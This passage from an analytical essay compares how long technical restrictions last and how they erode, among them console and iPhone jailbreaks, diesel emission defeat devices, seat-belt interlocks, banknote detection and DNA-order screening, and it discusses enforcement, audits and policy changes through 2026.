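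On the Xbox One, a separate security processor checks each stage of start-up, and the keys for one stage disappear before the next begins. Updates replace all the system software, so restarting returns the console to a known state. According to the abstract of a later talk, RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the keys also change between versions. So breaking one version of the software doesn't let an attacker read the next. This makes control over updates much more useful than it was on Blu-ray discs, where pirates could keep a key in reserve.

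Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, wrote that pirates had defeated every earlier console, but had not defeated the Xbox One or the PlayStation 4 in nearly six years. This was true of the Xbox One, but by then fail0verflow had run Linux on a PlayStation 4, and people were playing copied games on PlayStation 4s with old firmware.

Microsoft also let Xbox One owners pay $19 to switch the console into a developer mode, where they could legally install their own programs, including emulators, which imitate older consoles. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* remembers a Microsoft developer calling this a deliberate deterrent to hacking. The mode arrived more than two years after launch, so it can't explain why the console wasn't hacked before then.

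Hackers have since broken the Xbox One. In 2024 they published an exploit for one of its operating systems. The exploit also worked on the newer Xbox Series consoles and, by one user's account, let people extract games. In March 2026 the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack on the code that runs first when the console starts. Microsoft can't repair this code because it is part of the chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes the attack as the first break at this level in about 12 years and says it affects early hardware.

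The blog post *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) gives Microsoft's engineers little credit for how long the console went unhacked. It argues that nobody cared enough to spend months on it, because nearly all its games were also on PC, where pirates could get them more easily, and developer mode satisfied the hobbyists. One Hacker News commenter disagrees, saying that the people who had broken the Xbox 360 badly wanted to break this one too and "were just outgunned".

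The difficulty of the 2026 attack is some evidence that good engineering helped protect the console. Gaasedelen had to build new measuring equipment and restart the console a vast number of times, possibly millions. By contrast, when capable people finally examined the PlayStation 3 closely, they found blunders. A lack of interest may well explain why nobody managed the 2026 attack sooner, but it can't explain why the attack was so difficult.

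Four consoles give a rough idea of how the strength of a lock and an official outlet for hobbyists combine. The Wii had a weak lock and no outlet, and it lasted a month. The Xbox 360 had a much better lock and almost no outlet, and it kept homebrew out for a year. The PlayStation 3 had a flawed lock but allowed Linux, and it lasted almost four years. The Xbox One had a strong lock, a developer mode and few games worth stealing, and it lasted more than ten years. Both factors seem to help, but neither seems enough on its own to make a console last that long. Four consoles from different years are too few to show which factor matters more, and the judgement that a lock was weak comes partly from people who had already broken it.

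The 2026 break hardly matters to Microsoft because, as TechSpot pointed out, newer systems have largely replaced the Xbox One. The lock lasted through the years when Microsoft was selling games for the console, which was as long as it needed to last.

### The PlayStation 5 in 2026

In early September 2026, a hacker reported two flaws in the PlayStation 5 to HackerOne, a company that handles rewards for such reports, and learned that somebody else had already reported them. With no payment coming, the hacker announced plans to release them publicly (Parreno, 2026, *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon*). Sony issued new firmware, version 14.00, on 16 September. A jailbreak called Relapse followed on 29 September and works on versions 7.00 to 13.60 (Connor, 2026, *New PS5 jailbreak means almost every console can now be unlocked*).

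The repair therefore came 13 days before the break, which is about as well as update control can perform, but it still left most consoles exposed. Machines in shops had older firmware, and owners who wanted free games could refuse the update. Parker (2026), in *A New PS5 Jailbreak May Have Just Opened The Floodgates To Piracy*, explains that new games often need recent firmware, which should penalize people who refuse. But every game released before 16 September could potentially be copied, and users reported running one released the same day as Relapse. Sony also cuts modified consoles off from online play, which deters people who value it but not pirates who mostly play alone.

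Barr (2026), in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles, Xbox Says the One to Mod*, connects the surge of interest in hacking the PlayStation 5 to Sony's plan to stop making discs for new games by 2028, and to AI tools that help amateurs take software apart. As in 2010, Sony is taking away something its customers liked, but the evidence for a link is again mostly timing. The refused reward more directly explains why the hacker who found the flaws wanted to publish them. Barr also thinks that most players have neither the time nor the patience to modify a console.

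### iPhones

A jailbreak removes Apple's limits on what software an iPhone can run. When the first iPhone came out in 2007, jailbreaking was the only way to add apps. Hackers took 11 days to jailbreak it, by Steil's count, and one day to jailbreak the first iPad in 2010. On 14 October 2015, a Chinese team released a public jailbreaking tool for iOS 9 (Bentley 2015, *iOS 9 has been jailbroken*), four weeks after Apple released that version.

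iOS 26 went 326 days without a jailbreak. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026) reported that the tool, released in August, works only on the first two versions of iOS 26 and only on devices with chips that Apple introduced in 2018 and 2019. Owners can't go back to an old version to use it, because Apple decides which versions a phone will accept, according to SlashGear's *Can You Jailbreak iOS 26?*. The jailbreak therefore works only for people who own an old phone and haven't updated it for most of a year.

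Meanwhile, jailbreaking became less useful. Apple opened its App Store in 2008 and gradually built in features that had once required a jailbreak. Owners can now change much of the phone's appearance, and they can install some outside apps with Apple's developer tools. Bada (2026), in *La renaissance du jailbreak*, asks who still needs a jailbreak now that European rules have partly opened the iPhone. Fear of the law probably didn't cause the decline, because the United States has exempted phone jailbreaking from section 1201 since 2010.

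The App Store can't have been enough by itself to stop public jailbreaks, since they kept appearing quickly for years after it opened. Later, breaking an iPhone became harder and worth much more. Zerodium, a company that bought security flaws to sell to governments, offered $1 million for an iOS 9 break in September 2015 and up to $2 million for an iPhone break in January 2019. Apple raised the top reward in its own programme from $1 million to $2 million in 2025. These prices are only a rough guide to difficulty. The highest are for remote attacks on a stranger's phone, which are harder than a jailbreak with the owner's help, and prices also rise when governments want more flaws. In 2020 Zerodium stopped buying some kinds of iPhone flaw because it had too many. Still, anyone who gives away a jailbreak may now be giving up a large payment, and Apple will repair the flaw as soon as it is public.

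Recent events suggest that public jailbreaking tools have become much rarer than the ability to make them. In October 2026 the security firm Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro in Paris. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) described it as the first since iOS 9 to survive a restart. Later that month the firm jailbroke the new iPhone Duo within hours of its launch, but it hasn't released a tool, according to GadgetBond's *iPhone Duo jailbroken just hours after release* (2026). The iPhone Duo was broken as quickly as any device in the history of jailbreaking, but without a public tool, ordinary owners still can't get around its restrictions.

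### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards faster than Nvidia could supply them, and gamers couldn't find any. Nvidia designed a new card, the RTX 3060, to detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Before the card's launch in February, a spokesman said that a secure handshake between the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software through which a computer controls the card) would prevent anyone from removing the limit. The following month, Nvidia accidentally lifted the limit on some machines by publishing a test version of the driver that contained internal code for removing it. The company withdrew the driver, but copies stayed in circulation.

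Nvidia put a revised limiter into more of its cards from May 2021. In August the makers of a mining program got restricted cards up to about 70% of full speed, recovering two-fifths of the lost speed. In May 2022 NiceHash, a marketplace for mining, released software that restored full speed on most models. Then on 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a method of confirming transactions that needs no mining, which removed the main reason to defeat the limiter.

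Miners had a direct financial incentive to get around the limiter. If a card would have earned $4 a day at full speed, the limiter cost its owner about $60 a month, and a large miner might own thousands of cards. The workaround was software, so applying it to another card cost almost nothing. Even so, the revised limiter held fully for about three months and partly for another nine, which is better than the theory predicts. Miners could use a complete break on most restricted cards for only four months. It is much less clear whether gamers got more cards, because card prices stayed high through 2021 and miners could use the restricted cards at full speed for other currencies.

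### Speed and altitude limits in GPS receivers

Manufacturers programmed ordinary civilian GPS receivers to stop reporting a position above roughly 18,000 metres or 1,000 knots (about 1,850 km/h). They did this because Cold War export rules treated a receiver that worked at very high speed and altitude as military equipment, since it could guide a missile. Similar controls outlived the Cold War. An airliner cruises at about 12,000 metres and 900 km/h, so almost nobody meets the limits by accident, but hobbyists who send balloons to 30,000 metres do exceed the altitude limit. Some receivers stop reporting when they pass either limit, and others only when they pass both, which a slow balloon does not do. Balloonists can therefore buy the second kind instead of having to defeat the restriction. The limits have lasted for decades with little tamper resistance, mainly because few people want to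 exceed them. Location checks on AI chips would not have this advantage against smugglers. The limits' long life is also little evidence of how well they stop a government that wants a missile, since it can build its own receiver.

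## Field surveys and the political record: diesel emission controls and seat-belt interlocks

Unlike the limits in GPS receivers, diesel emission controls affect owners every working day. American owners removed them from hundreds of thousands of pickups between 2009 and 2019, and since 2025 the federal government has been weakening the rules behind them. False alarms from faulty sensors have given owners a reason to tamper with the controls and politicians a reason to repeal the rules.

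### How a truck enforces the use of its exhaust fluid

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which can trigger asthma attacks and help form ozone and fine particles. Most American diesel trucks built since about 2010 remove most of their NOx by selective catalytic reduction, or SCR. The truck sprays diesel exhaust fluid, a solution of urea in water, into the hot exhaust. The urea turns into ammonia, which reacts with the NOx on a catalyst to produce nitrogen and water.

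An engine can run without the fluid, but its NOx emissions could rise about a hundredfold, according to the California Air Resources Board (2026), the state's air pollution regulator. A driver who goes without it saves a modest amount of money, while other people breathe the exhaust. The fluid costs about $3.50 a gallon, according to *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) by the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and others, and a gallon treats about 50 gallons of diesel. A long-haul truck that burns 15,000 gallons a year would need 300 gallons of fluid, costing $1,050.

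To make drivers buy the fluid, manufacturers program the truck to check for it. One sensor measures the level in the tank, another checks that the liquid contains enough urea, and others measure NOx in the exhaust. When the sensors detect an empty tank, poor fluid or a fault, the truck warns the driver and starts counting hours of driving. If nobody corrects the problem, the truck loses speed or power in stages, which the industry calls a derate. A 2023 federal rule set the stages for 2027 models. A long-haul truck could go no faster than 65 mph once it detected a fault, 50 mph after 20 hours of driving and 25 mph after 164 hours. Under earlier guidance, trucks slowed to 5 mph after four hours.

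The truck relies on sensor readings, so a failed sensor can slow it even when the tank is full of good fluid. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) acknowledges that urea sensors have among the highest failure rates of any SCR part.

### Counting the tampered pickups

EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimated that owners had removed the emission controls from 557,478 large pickups between 2009 and 2019, about 15% of the pickups built with such controls. DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020) described the EPA report, published in November 2020, as apparently the first attempt in any country to measure emissions tampering.

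The EPA estimated the number of tampered trucks from sales of the software that an owner needs to run a truck without its emission controls, not from inspections. Sellers generally lock each copy to one vehicle, so the agency counted each sale as one tampered truck. This gave 352,109 confirmed trucks. Some records came from distributors that had made only part of a product's sales. The EPA assumed that these records covered 25%, 50% or 75% of the total, depending on how many other shops offered the product, and scaled the figures up. These adjustments added 205,369 trucks, more than a third of the final estimate.

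The total is therefore quite uncertain. It could be too high if the distributors had a larger share of sales than the EPA assumed, or if some buyers never installed the software. It could also be too low, because investigators had no sales data for 12 of the 57 products they knew of, and because it leaves out trucks that kept some of their controls. The confirmed sales alone come to 9% of the fleet. Both percentages compare eleven years of sales with the trucks registered in 2016 alone, and the EPA warned that it was not estimating how common tampering was nationwide.

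Owners tampered with emission controls to avoid the cost and time of maintaining them, to save fuel, to get more power or to customise their trucks. Reichley (2026) reports in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel 'defeat devices' raise pollution concern* that one business charged up to $4,500 per truck. Even a long-haul truck would take more than four years to recover that amount from savings on diesel exhaust fluid, so these customers must have expected to gain much more in other ways, such as fewer repairs.

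False alarms about the fluid can't explain most of the tampering in the EPA's count, because only about 204,000 of the 557,000 trucks had SCR. The others had older controls, such as particle filters, that don't use the fluid. About half of the tampering took place in the truck's first three years, when many trucks were probably still under warranty. A breakdown would have taken up the owner's time but not necessarily cost much money. Particle filters break down too, though, and the EPA's records don't show how many owners tampered after a fault.

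About 85% of the trucks kept their controls, so the restriction survived by a simple count, but it did much worse when measured by pollution. A pickup with all its controls removed emits 30 to 300 times as much NOx as an intact one. The EPA calculated that the tampered trucks affected air quality as much as adding more than 9 million intact ones, when only about 3.8 million pickups built with controls were on the road.

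American law bans both tampering with emission controls and selling tools for it. In 2020 an individual who tampered with a truck faced a civil penalty of up to $4,819, not much more than the price of the most expensive tampering service. The EPA concentrated on the tools' makers and sellers instead, and in a few years resolved more than 70 civil cases involving over a million devices.

### The rollback of 2025 and 2026

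EPA administrator Lee Zeldin visited all 50 states in his first year and heard complaints from truckers and farmers about sudden losses of power. In August 2025 the agency issued guidance that let manufacturers reprogram existing vehicles to slow down later and more gently. Engine and truck makers supported the change, according to School Transportation News' *Engine Truck Manufacturers Support EPA Easing Derate of SCR Diesel Emissions Controls*. By July 2026 they had made new software available for more than a million engines, according to an EPA timeline (2026). Because manufacturers controlled the software updates, they could easily loosen the restriction on vehicles already sold.

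In February 2026 the EPA said it would seek to end the power cuts permanently, as Overdrive's *EPA looks to permanently end diesel derates due to DEF, aftertreatment problems* (2026) reported. It also demanded failure data from 14 manufacturers. In March, citing preliminary findings from that data, it told manufacturers they could remove the urea sensors and rely on NOx sensors, which measure the pollution itself. This could reduce false alarms while keeping the restriction.

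Tampering remained illegal, but the government was scaling back enforcement. In January 2026 the EPA and the Justice Department each adopted a policy of no longer bringing criminal cases over tampering, according to Van Ness Feldman's *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-era Heavy Duty Truck Rules* (2026), a law firm's summary. In June a presidential memorandum told the EPA to consider also giving low priority to some civil cases involving owners who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to the original configuration.

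On 3 July President Trump pardoned nine people convicted of tampering. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) describes each case. One man had tampered with at least 13 trucks at his own logistics company. Another, Aaron Rudolf, had been involved in the sale or installation of more than 250,000 devices, and he and his company faced $10 million in fines and penalties. At least three of the nine had been sentenced to between four months and a year in prison. Many convicted mechanics say they were helping people who couldn't afford to repair their pollution controls. Rudolf's case suggests that a few sellers supplied much of the market. If so, prosecuting sellers may have limited tampering more than the small number of convictions implies.

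Six days after the pardons, the EPA proposed to end mandatory power cuts on new engines. A warning light and a periodic 90-second sound would replace them, though manufacturers could still cut power to protect the engine. The current approach could continue through model year 2028. The EPA also asked for comments on letting manufacturers make the same change to vehicles already in use.

| Rule or guidance | Applies to | Time until last stage | Last stage |
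|---|---|---:|---|
| Guidance, 2007–2013 | Highway trucks | 4 hours | 5 mph |
| Rule, 2023 | Highway trucks from model year 2027 | 30 to 164 hours | 25 mph |
| Guidance, August 2025 | Farm and construction machines | 100 hours, previously 4 | No restart, idling only, or half torque |
| Proposal, July 2026 | New highway engines and other machines | No power cut | Light and sound |

Some officials want to go further. In July the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Supports EPA Delay of Tier 4 Requirements* (2026) called for the EPA to drop the exhaust fluid requirement altogether. The office represents small businesses within the federal government.

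### Would ending the power cuts increase pollution?

The EPA argues that the engine power cuts do serious harm when a part fails, and it has heard from people who lost harvests or had trucks stranded. Drivers have used diesel exhaust fluid for over a decade and can buy it almost anywhere, so the agency sees no reason why access or familiarity would change how much they use. In its fact sheet, *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), the agency promises savings of $12 billion and says the proposal would keep almost 90% of the NOx reductions expected from the 2023 rule.

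We can learn little about the power cuts from either number. According to the EPA impact analysis published with the proposal, the $12 billion is $37 billion in savings from shorter warranties minus $25 billion in higher operating costs. The NOx figure leaves out any effect of ending the power cuts, which the agency said it couldn't estimate. Without the cuts, some drivers might stop using the fluid, while others might be less frustrated and keep a system they would otherwise have removed. Pollution would generally rise if the first group were larger, but the EPA doesn't know which group is larger.

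The California Air Resources Board objects that the EPA is relying on anecdotes. It wants a scientific survey of how often false alarms occur in trucking fleets, and says manufacturers' warranty data may miss repairs made after a warranty expires. It would prefer that manufacturers make better sensors. The same EPA proposal would drop the longer warranties due in 2027, so more owners would have to pay for failed sensors, which could give them more reason to tamper. The board also says that tampering with California trucks fell dramatically after power cuts were introduced, which would be important evidence, but it gives no figures.

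Environmental and health groups expect more pollution. The Environmental Protection Network argues in *EPN Comments on Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that alerts alone would make compliance effectively voluntary. Laura Kate Bender of the American Lung Association told Reichley that medium and heavy trucks were 6% of vehicles but produced 59% of NOx from road traffic, so even a small fall in compliance could matter.

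The Environmental Defense Fund, Natural Resources Defense Council and others modelled what would happen if some heavy vehicles stopped using the fluid:

| Share of heavy vehicles not using the fluid | Extra NOx, 2027–2055 (million US tons) | Increase over expected total | Premature deaths |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 2.4 to 4.3 | 21% to 38% | 16,200 to 37,300 |
| 20% | 23.8 to 42.0 | 211% to 372% | 156,000 to 347,000 |

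The ranges come from two assumed emission rates and two analyses, one of which stops at 2050. The harm grows almost in proportion to the share of vehicles, so the result depends mainly on a number the groups chose rather than measured. The EPA's pickup estimate makes 2% look plausible, but it isn't good evidence for 20% of commercial trucks, which have different owners and uses. California's regulator also had to assume a number. In its model, ending the power cuts raises tampering with heavy trucks from 2% to 4.4%, which leads to about 1,500 more premature deaths in the state by 2050.

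### What has happened so far

Nobody appears to have published data on whether tampering has risen since criminal enforcement stopped. The 2020 estimate relied on sales records that investigators obtained through enforcement cases, so a government that brings fewer cases will learn less about how common tampering is. Roadside emission measurements or state inspections could provide the missing data.

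The rule was not final in mid-November 2026, when Clark (2026) wrote in *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* that fleets were still waiting for it. A coalition of States and Cities (2026) opposes the proposal and argues that parts of it break the rules on public consultation. Federal law also leaves states free to regulate vehicles already on the road. Van Ness Feldman expects state inspections would at least require drivers to deal with a warning before renewing a registration.

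A later president could resume prosecutions without changing any regulation. Restoring the power cuts after a final rule would take longer, because the EPA would have to repeat the rulemaking process and manufacturers would have to redesign their software.

### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

An earlier American restriction disappeared much faster. From August 1973 the federal government required most new cars to have a seat-belt interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. Drivers hated it. It affected every trip, and the sensor in the passenger seat could register a dog or a bag of groceries as an unbelted person.

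Congress responded in October 1974, about 14 months after the requirement took effect. It barred the government from requiring interlocks or any warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. Manufacturers soon stopped fitting the device.

The interlock had roughly doubled belt use by the time Congress ended it, even though about four in ten drivers were getting around it. Leon Robertson, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, observed drivers on the road and reported in 1975 that 59% of those in cars with the interlock wore a belt, compared with 28% in cars from the previous model year, which had only a buzzer and a light. The roughly 41% who were unbelted in interlock cars are not the share who had disabled the device, because some had unbuckled after starting the engine, and some belted drivers may have disabled it too.

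The seat-belt interlock annoyed nearly all new-car buyers within a single year, which probably explains its quick repeal. Breath-test interlocks, by contrast, have lasted for decades, probably in part because convicted drunk drivers have few political allies. Diesel power cuts fall between the two. They affect fewer people than the seat-belt interlock did, and only when something goes wrong. But truckers and farmers are well organised, whereas the benefits of cleaner air are spread over millions of people who will never know which truck harmed them.

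The EPA cites two recent studies of seat-belt reminders to support its proposed alerts. In one, Kidd and Singer (2019) tested persistent warning sounds and a device that limited the car's speed on drivers who didn't always wear a belt. Both raised belt use by about a third, which suggests that a sufficiently annoying sound can work as well as a physical limit. But the comparison with diesel trucks is weak, because wearing a belt is free and protects the driver, whereas exhaust fluid costs money and mostly protects other people. The EPA says it is unclear how its alerts would change drivers' behaviour.

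### DJI's drones

A company can also withdraw a restriction that no law requires. For about a decade DJI, the Chinese firm that dominates the consumer drone market, programmed its aircraft not to fly near airports and other sensitive sites unless the pilot got permission to unlock the area. In January 2025, days after a drone hit a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles, it replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. DJI said that pilots should be responsible for obeying airspace rules, and that waiting for permission had delayed legitimate flights, including some by emergency services. American regulators had never required the blocks, so DJI could remove them with a software update, including from drones it had already sold.

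## Audits of screening: banknotes, DNA orders and illegal images

Screening stops certain requests and allows the rest, much as DJI's blocks kept drones out of certain places and let them fly everywhere else. A photocopier won't copy a banknote, a DNA supplier holds back an order that matches a dangerous virus, and a social network removes a known image of child abuse. A screen's success therefore depends mostly on how much of the market uses it and how often it is wrong, and both are hard to find out.

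| | Banknotes | DNA orders | Known abuse images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who screens | Makers of copiers and image software that agree to | Suppliers that agree to, and by late 2027 all that sell to US federal grantees | Mostly platforms that choose to |
| What they match | Marks in the note's design | Sequences from listed pathogens and toxins | Fingerprints of images that analysts have confirmed |
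| Share covered | No figure | About 80% of output, by an older estimate | No figure, but Meta sent about 85% of US reports in 2023 |
| Published misses | None | 36 of 38 suppliers in one disputed audit | No rate for known images; misses all new ones |
| Published false positives | None | No industry-wide rate | 1 in 50 billion, by a developer's estimate |

### Banknotes

Central banks began to worry about colour copiers in the early 1990s. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of large economies, authorised a system to stop people from counterfeiting money on home computers, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which developed it. The CBCDG says its members now include 36 central banks and note printing authorities.

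The system looks for marks that central banks put in the note's design. One is a digital watermark, a faint pattern that software can read but people don't notice. Currency News describes this watermark, made by the American company Digimarc, as central to the system. Many notes also carry a pattern of small circles that colour copiers recognise. Markus Kuhn, who had unscrambled pay-TV a few years earlier, identified this pattern in 2002. When a copier or program detects a protected note, it stops the job and alerts the user.

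Manufacturers take part voluntarily, and it costs them little because the central banks supply the detector. In January 2004, after users found that Photoshop wouldn't open pictures of money, Adobe, which makes Photoshop, confirmed that it had added the detector at the central banks' request. Some designers complained, with reason. The software can't detect what a picture is for, and American law allows colour pictures of banknotes that are much larger or smaller than the real thing, although few people ever need them.

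CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* says consumers will notice no difference in their products' performance. The group doesn't appear to have published a false-positive rate. The rate is probably very low, since detecting a deliberate mark is much easier than judging what a picture shows. Frequent false alarms would also have drawn more complaints in over twenty years.

It is harder to say how much counterfeiting the system prevents. The European Central Bank counted 594,000 fake euro notes in 2004 and 554,000 in 2024. The number of genuine notes roughly tripled in that time, so fakes fell from more than 60 per million genuine notes to 18 per million. But the bank also introduced a new series of notes that are harder to imitate, which may explain some or all of the fall.

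American figures point the other way. In 1995 less than 1% of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States came from inkjet or laser printers. By 2013, nine years after the system came into use, the share was nearly 60%. Home printers had become much better and cheaper, and the share might have risen further without the system. To judge its effect, we would need the number of attempts that copiers and programs blocked, which neither set of figures includes. The figures also can't show how many people never tried because they expected to be blocked.

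Central banks can live with this uncertainty because they can live with some fakes. CBCDG calls society's overall losses from counterfeiting "generally limited".

### How suppliers check DNA orders

A researcher who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes and ships the DNA. About 200 companies supply gene-length DNA, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from an American think tank. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) puts the American share of sales higher, at 55% of the world market, though it still calls the industry competitive and fragmented.

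Some companies were already screening orders in the early 2000s, but many weren't. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, think it likely that suppliers took the story as a warning about their reputation. In 2009 five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to a common procedure:

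1. The supplier checks who the customer is and looks for the name on government lists of prohibited buyers.
2. Software compares the order with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins and with public collections of gene sequences. It also works out which proteins the DNA would produce and compares those, because different DNA can produce the same protein.
3. If the software finds a worrying match, an expert accepts the order, investigates the customer further or refuses.
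4. The supplier keeps a record for at least eight years.

Consortium members handle an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. IFP's goal for 2030 is also 80%, but of companies rather than output. A few large suppliers can make most of the world's synthetic DNA while many small ones don't screen their orders.

The paper comes from staff at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds DNA screening projects. In 2025 they helped to model how the risk falls as more suppliers screen. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% made almost no difference, but the benefit rose quickly once the share passed 50% to 60%. The model includes deterrence as well as refused orders, since an attacker who doesn't know which suppliers screen may be afraid to order from any of them.

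IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where LoJack was available, although fewer than 2% of cars had it. The comparison probably makes screening look more effective than it is at low coverage. A professional thief who steals 50 cars, each with a 2% chance of having a transmitter, has a 64% chance of stealing at least one that has it, whereas somebody planning an attack may place only a handful of orders. The argument is much stronger at 80% coverage, because even a single order is likely to reach a supplier that screens.

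### The cost of reviewing orders

Software can compare DNA sequences very cheaply, and some programs are free. Most of the cost of screening is paying experts to review orders, which has been a problem for suppliers from the start. In 2009, two large manufacturers proposed replacing expert review with an automatic check against a fixed list. The check would have been faster and cheaper, but critics thought it would catch less than the methods many firms already used, and the two companies dropped the idea within months. The price of DNA has kept falling since then, which leaves less revenue from each order to pay an expert.

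AI may solve part of this problem. A study cited by IFP found that checking a customer's background cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and that the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210. If a new customer placed a single $70 order, the human check would cost 20% of the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2%.

Nobody seems to have a reliable false-positive rate for the whole industry. To calculate one, suppliers would first have to agree which sequences should trigger an alarm, but they use different databases and rules. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* adds that the breadth of biological risks makes accuracy hard to assess. An industry group set up in 2024 has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, but Epstein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that it had not yet issued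 a standard or a set of test orders. As the earlier calculation showed, dangerous orders are so rare that nearly all alarms will be false even if the false-positive rate is low.

### Two audits

In 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers filled test orders that the researchers thought should have raised an alarm. The consortium, to which twelve of the companies belonged, called the study misleading, saying that suppliers knew the orders were connected with well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that its members had screened them correctly.

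That objection is reasonable, because a supplier that recognises a sensitive sequence may still send it to a trusted laboratory. The audit therefore doesn't show how many of the 36 would have sent the same order to a stranger. But IFP says that several unpublished studies, including one its contributors worked on, also found screening inadequate. The researchers kept the results private to avoid revealing which suppliers are weak. That makes sense, but it means outsiders can't check the numbers.

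The other audit tested software instead of companies. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study published in *Science*, found that some screening programs could miss AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins, and that a software patch reduced the share missed to about 3%.

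The repair is a good example of update control. Suppliers run these programs themselves and want them to work, so a fix doesn't have to reach millions of reluctant owners, as it would with a console. But the 3% figure comes from one set of test sequences, and later AI tools may do better against the repaired software. For now, some suppliers don't screen at all, so an attacker has less need of AI, and IFP therefore puts wider coverage first.

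No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so real attacks provide no evidence of whether screening works. Screening may have helped, or nobody capable may have tried. Epstein and colleagues report that some experts regard screening requirements as largely for show, because institutions already oversee their researchers. Others fear that AI will let many more people misuse the technology, and want everyone to screen.

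### From guidance to law

The US government first published guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, and left it voluntary. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that declared they were screening, starting in April 2025. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government's page on it, told readers to wait for the new version. Epstein and colleagues found researchers confused about which rules still applied.

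The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. NIST will also test the suppliers instead of relying on their assurances. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

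The rule also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine will have to refuse any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised. The screening is then a lock on a device the customer owns rather than a check by a supplier, so it has the weaknesses that the locks on consoles had. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warned that the rule applies only to new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require it.

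The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Many suppliers may screen all their customers because federal grantees make up so much of the market. Foreign suppliers can have the same incentive. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the US market could spread screening further than diplomacy would. But a supplier with only private customers gains nothing from screening and can charge less than suppliers that screen.

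Certification may also weaken deterrence. IFP advises against public lists of suppliers that screen, since everyone could then work out which ones don't. Grantees, however, need some way to find out who is certified. A law that covered every supplier would avoid this problem, and several governments are considering one:

| Place | Measure | Latest known status | Who would have to screen |
|---|---|---|---|
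| United States | White House policy | Issued November 2026 | Suppliers to federal grantees |
| United States | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Introduced January 2026, not passed | All suppliers selling in the country |
| California | Assembly Bill 1864 | Proposed 2026 | Suppliers, under a state law |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Proposed December 2025, under consideration in June 2026 | Suppliers of DNA |
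| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary, with a mandate named as a priority | Nobody yet |
| New Zealand | Screening bill | Introduced | Suppliers, if it passes |

A British cost-benefit analysis estimated that mandatory screening of DNA orders would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, mostly by preventing pandemics. The estimate depends heavily on the probability of an attack that causes a pandemic, which nobody knows.

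Unusually, much of the industry wants a law requiring screening. DNA manufacturers joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in signing an open letter for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers that screen pay for it while the public gets the benefit, so they have a commercial reason to want a mandate that imposes the same cost on their rivals. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the chief executive of a DNA manufacturer favors a national law over different rules in each state.

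Laws could also arrive after the technology has moved on. The day after the White House published its policy, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote in Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening gene-length orders is no longer a sufficient safeguard by itself. They remain optimistic about better methods but accept that screening may become less robust than they had hoped. This concession deserves some weight because Sentinel Bio has promoted screening for years.

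### Matching known images of child abuse

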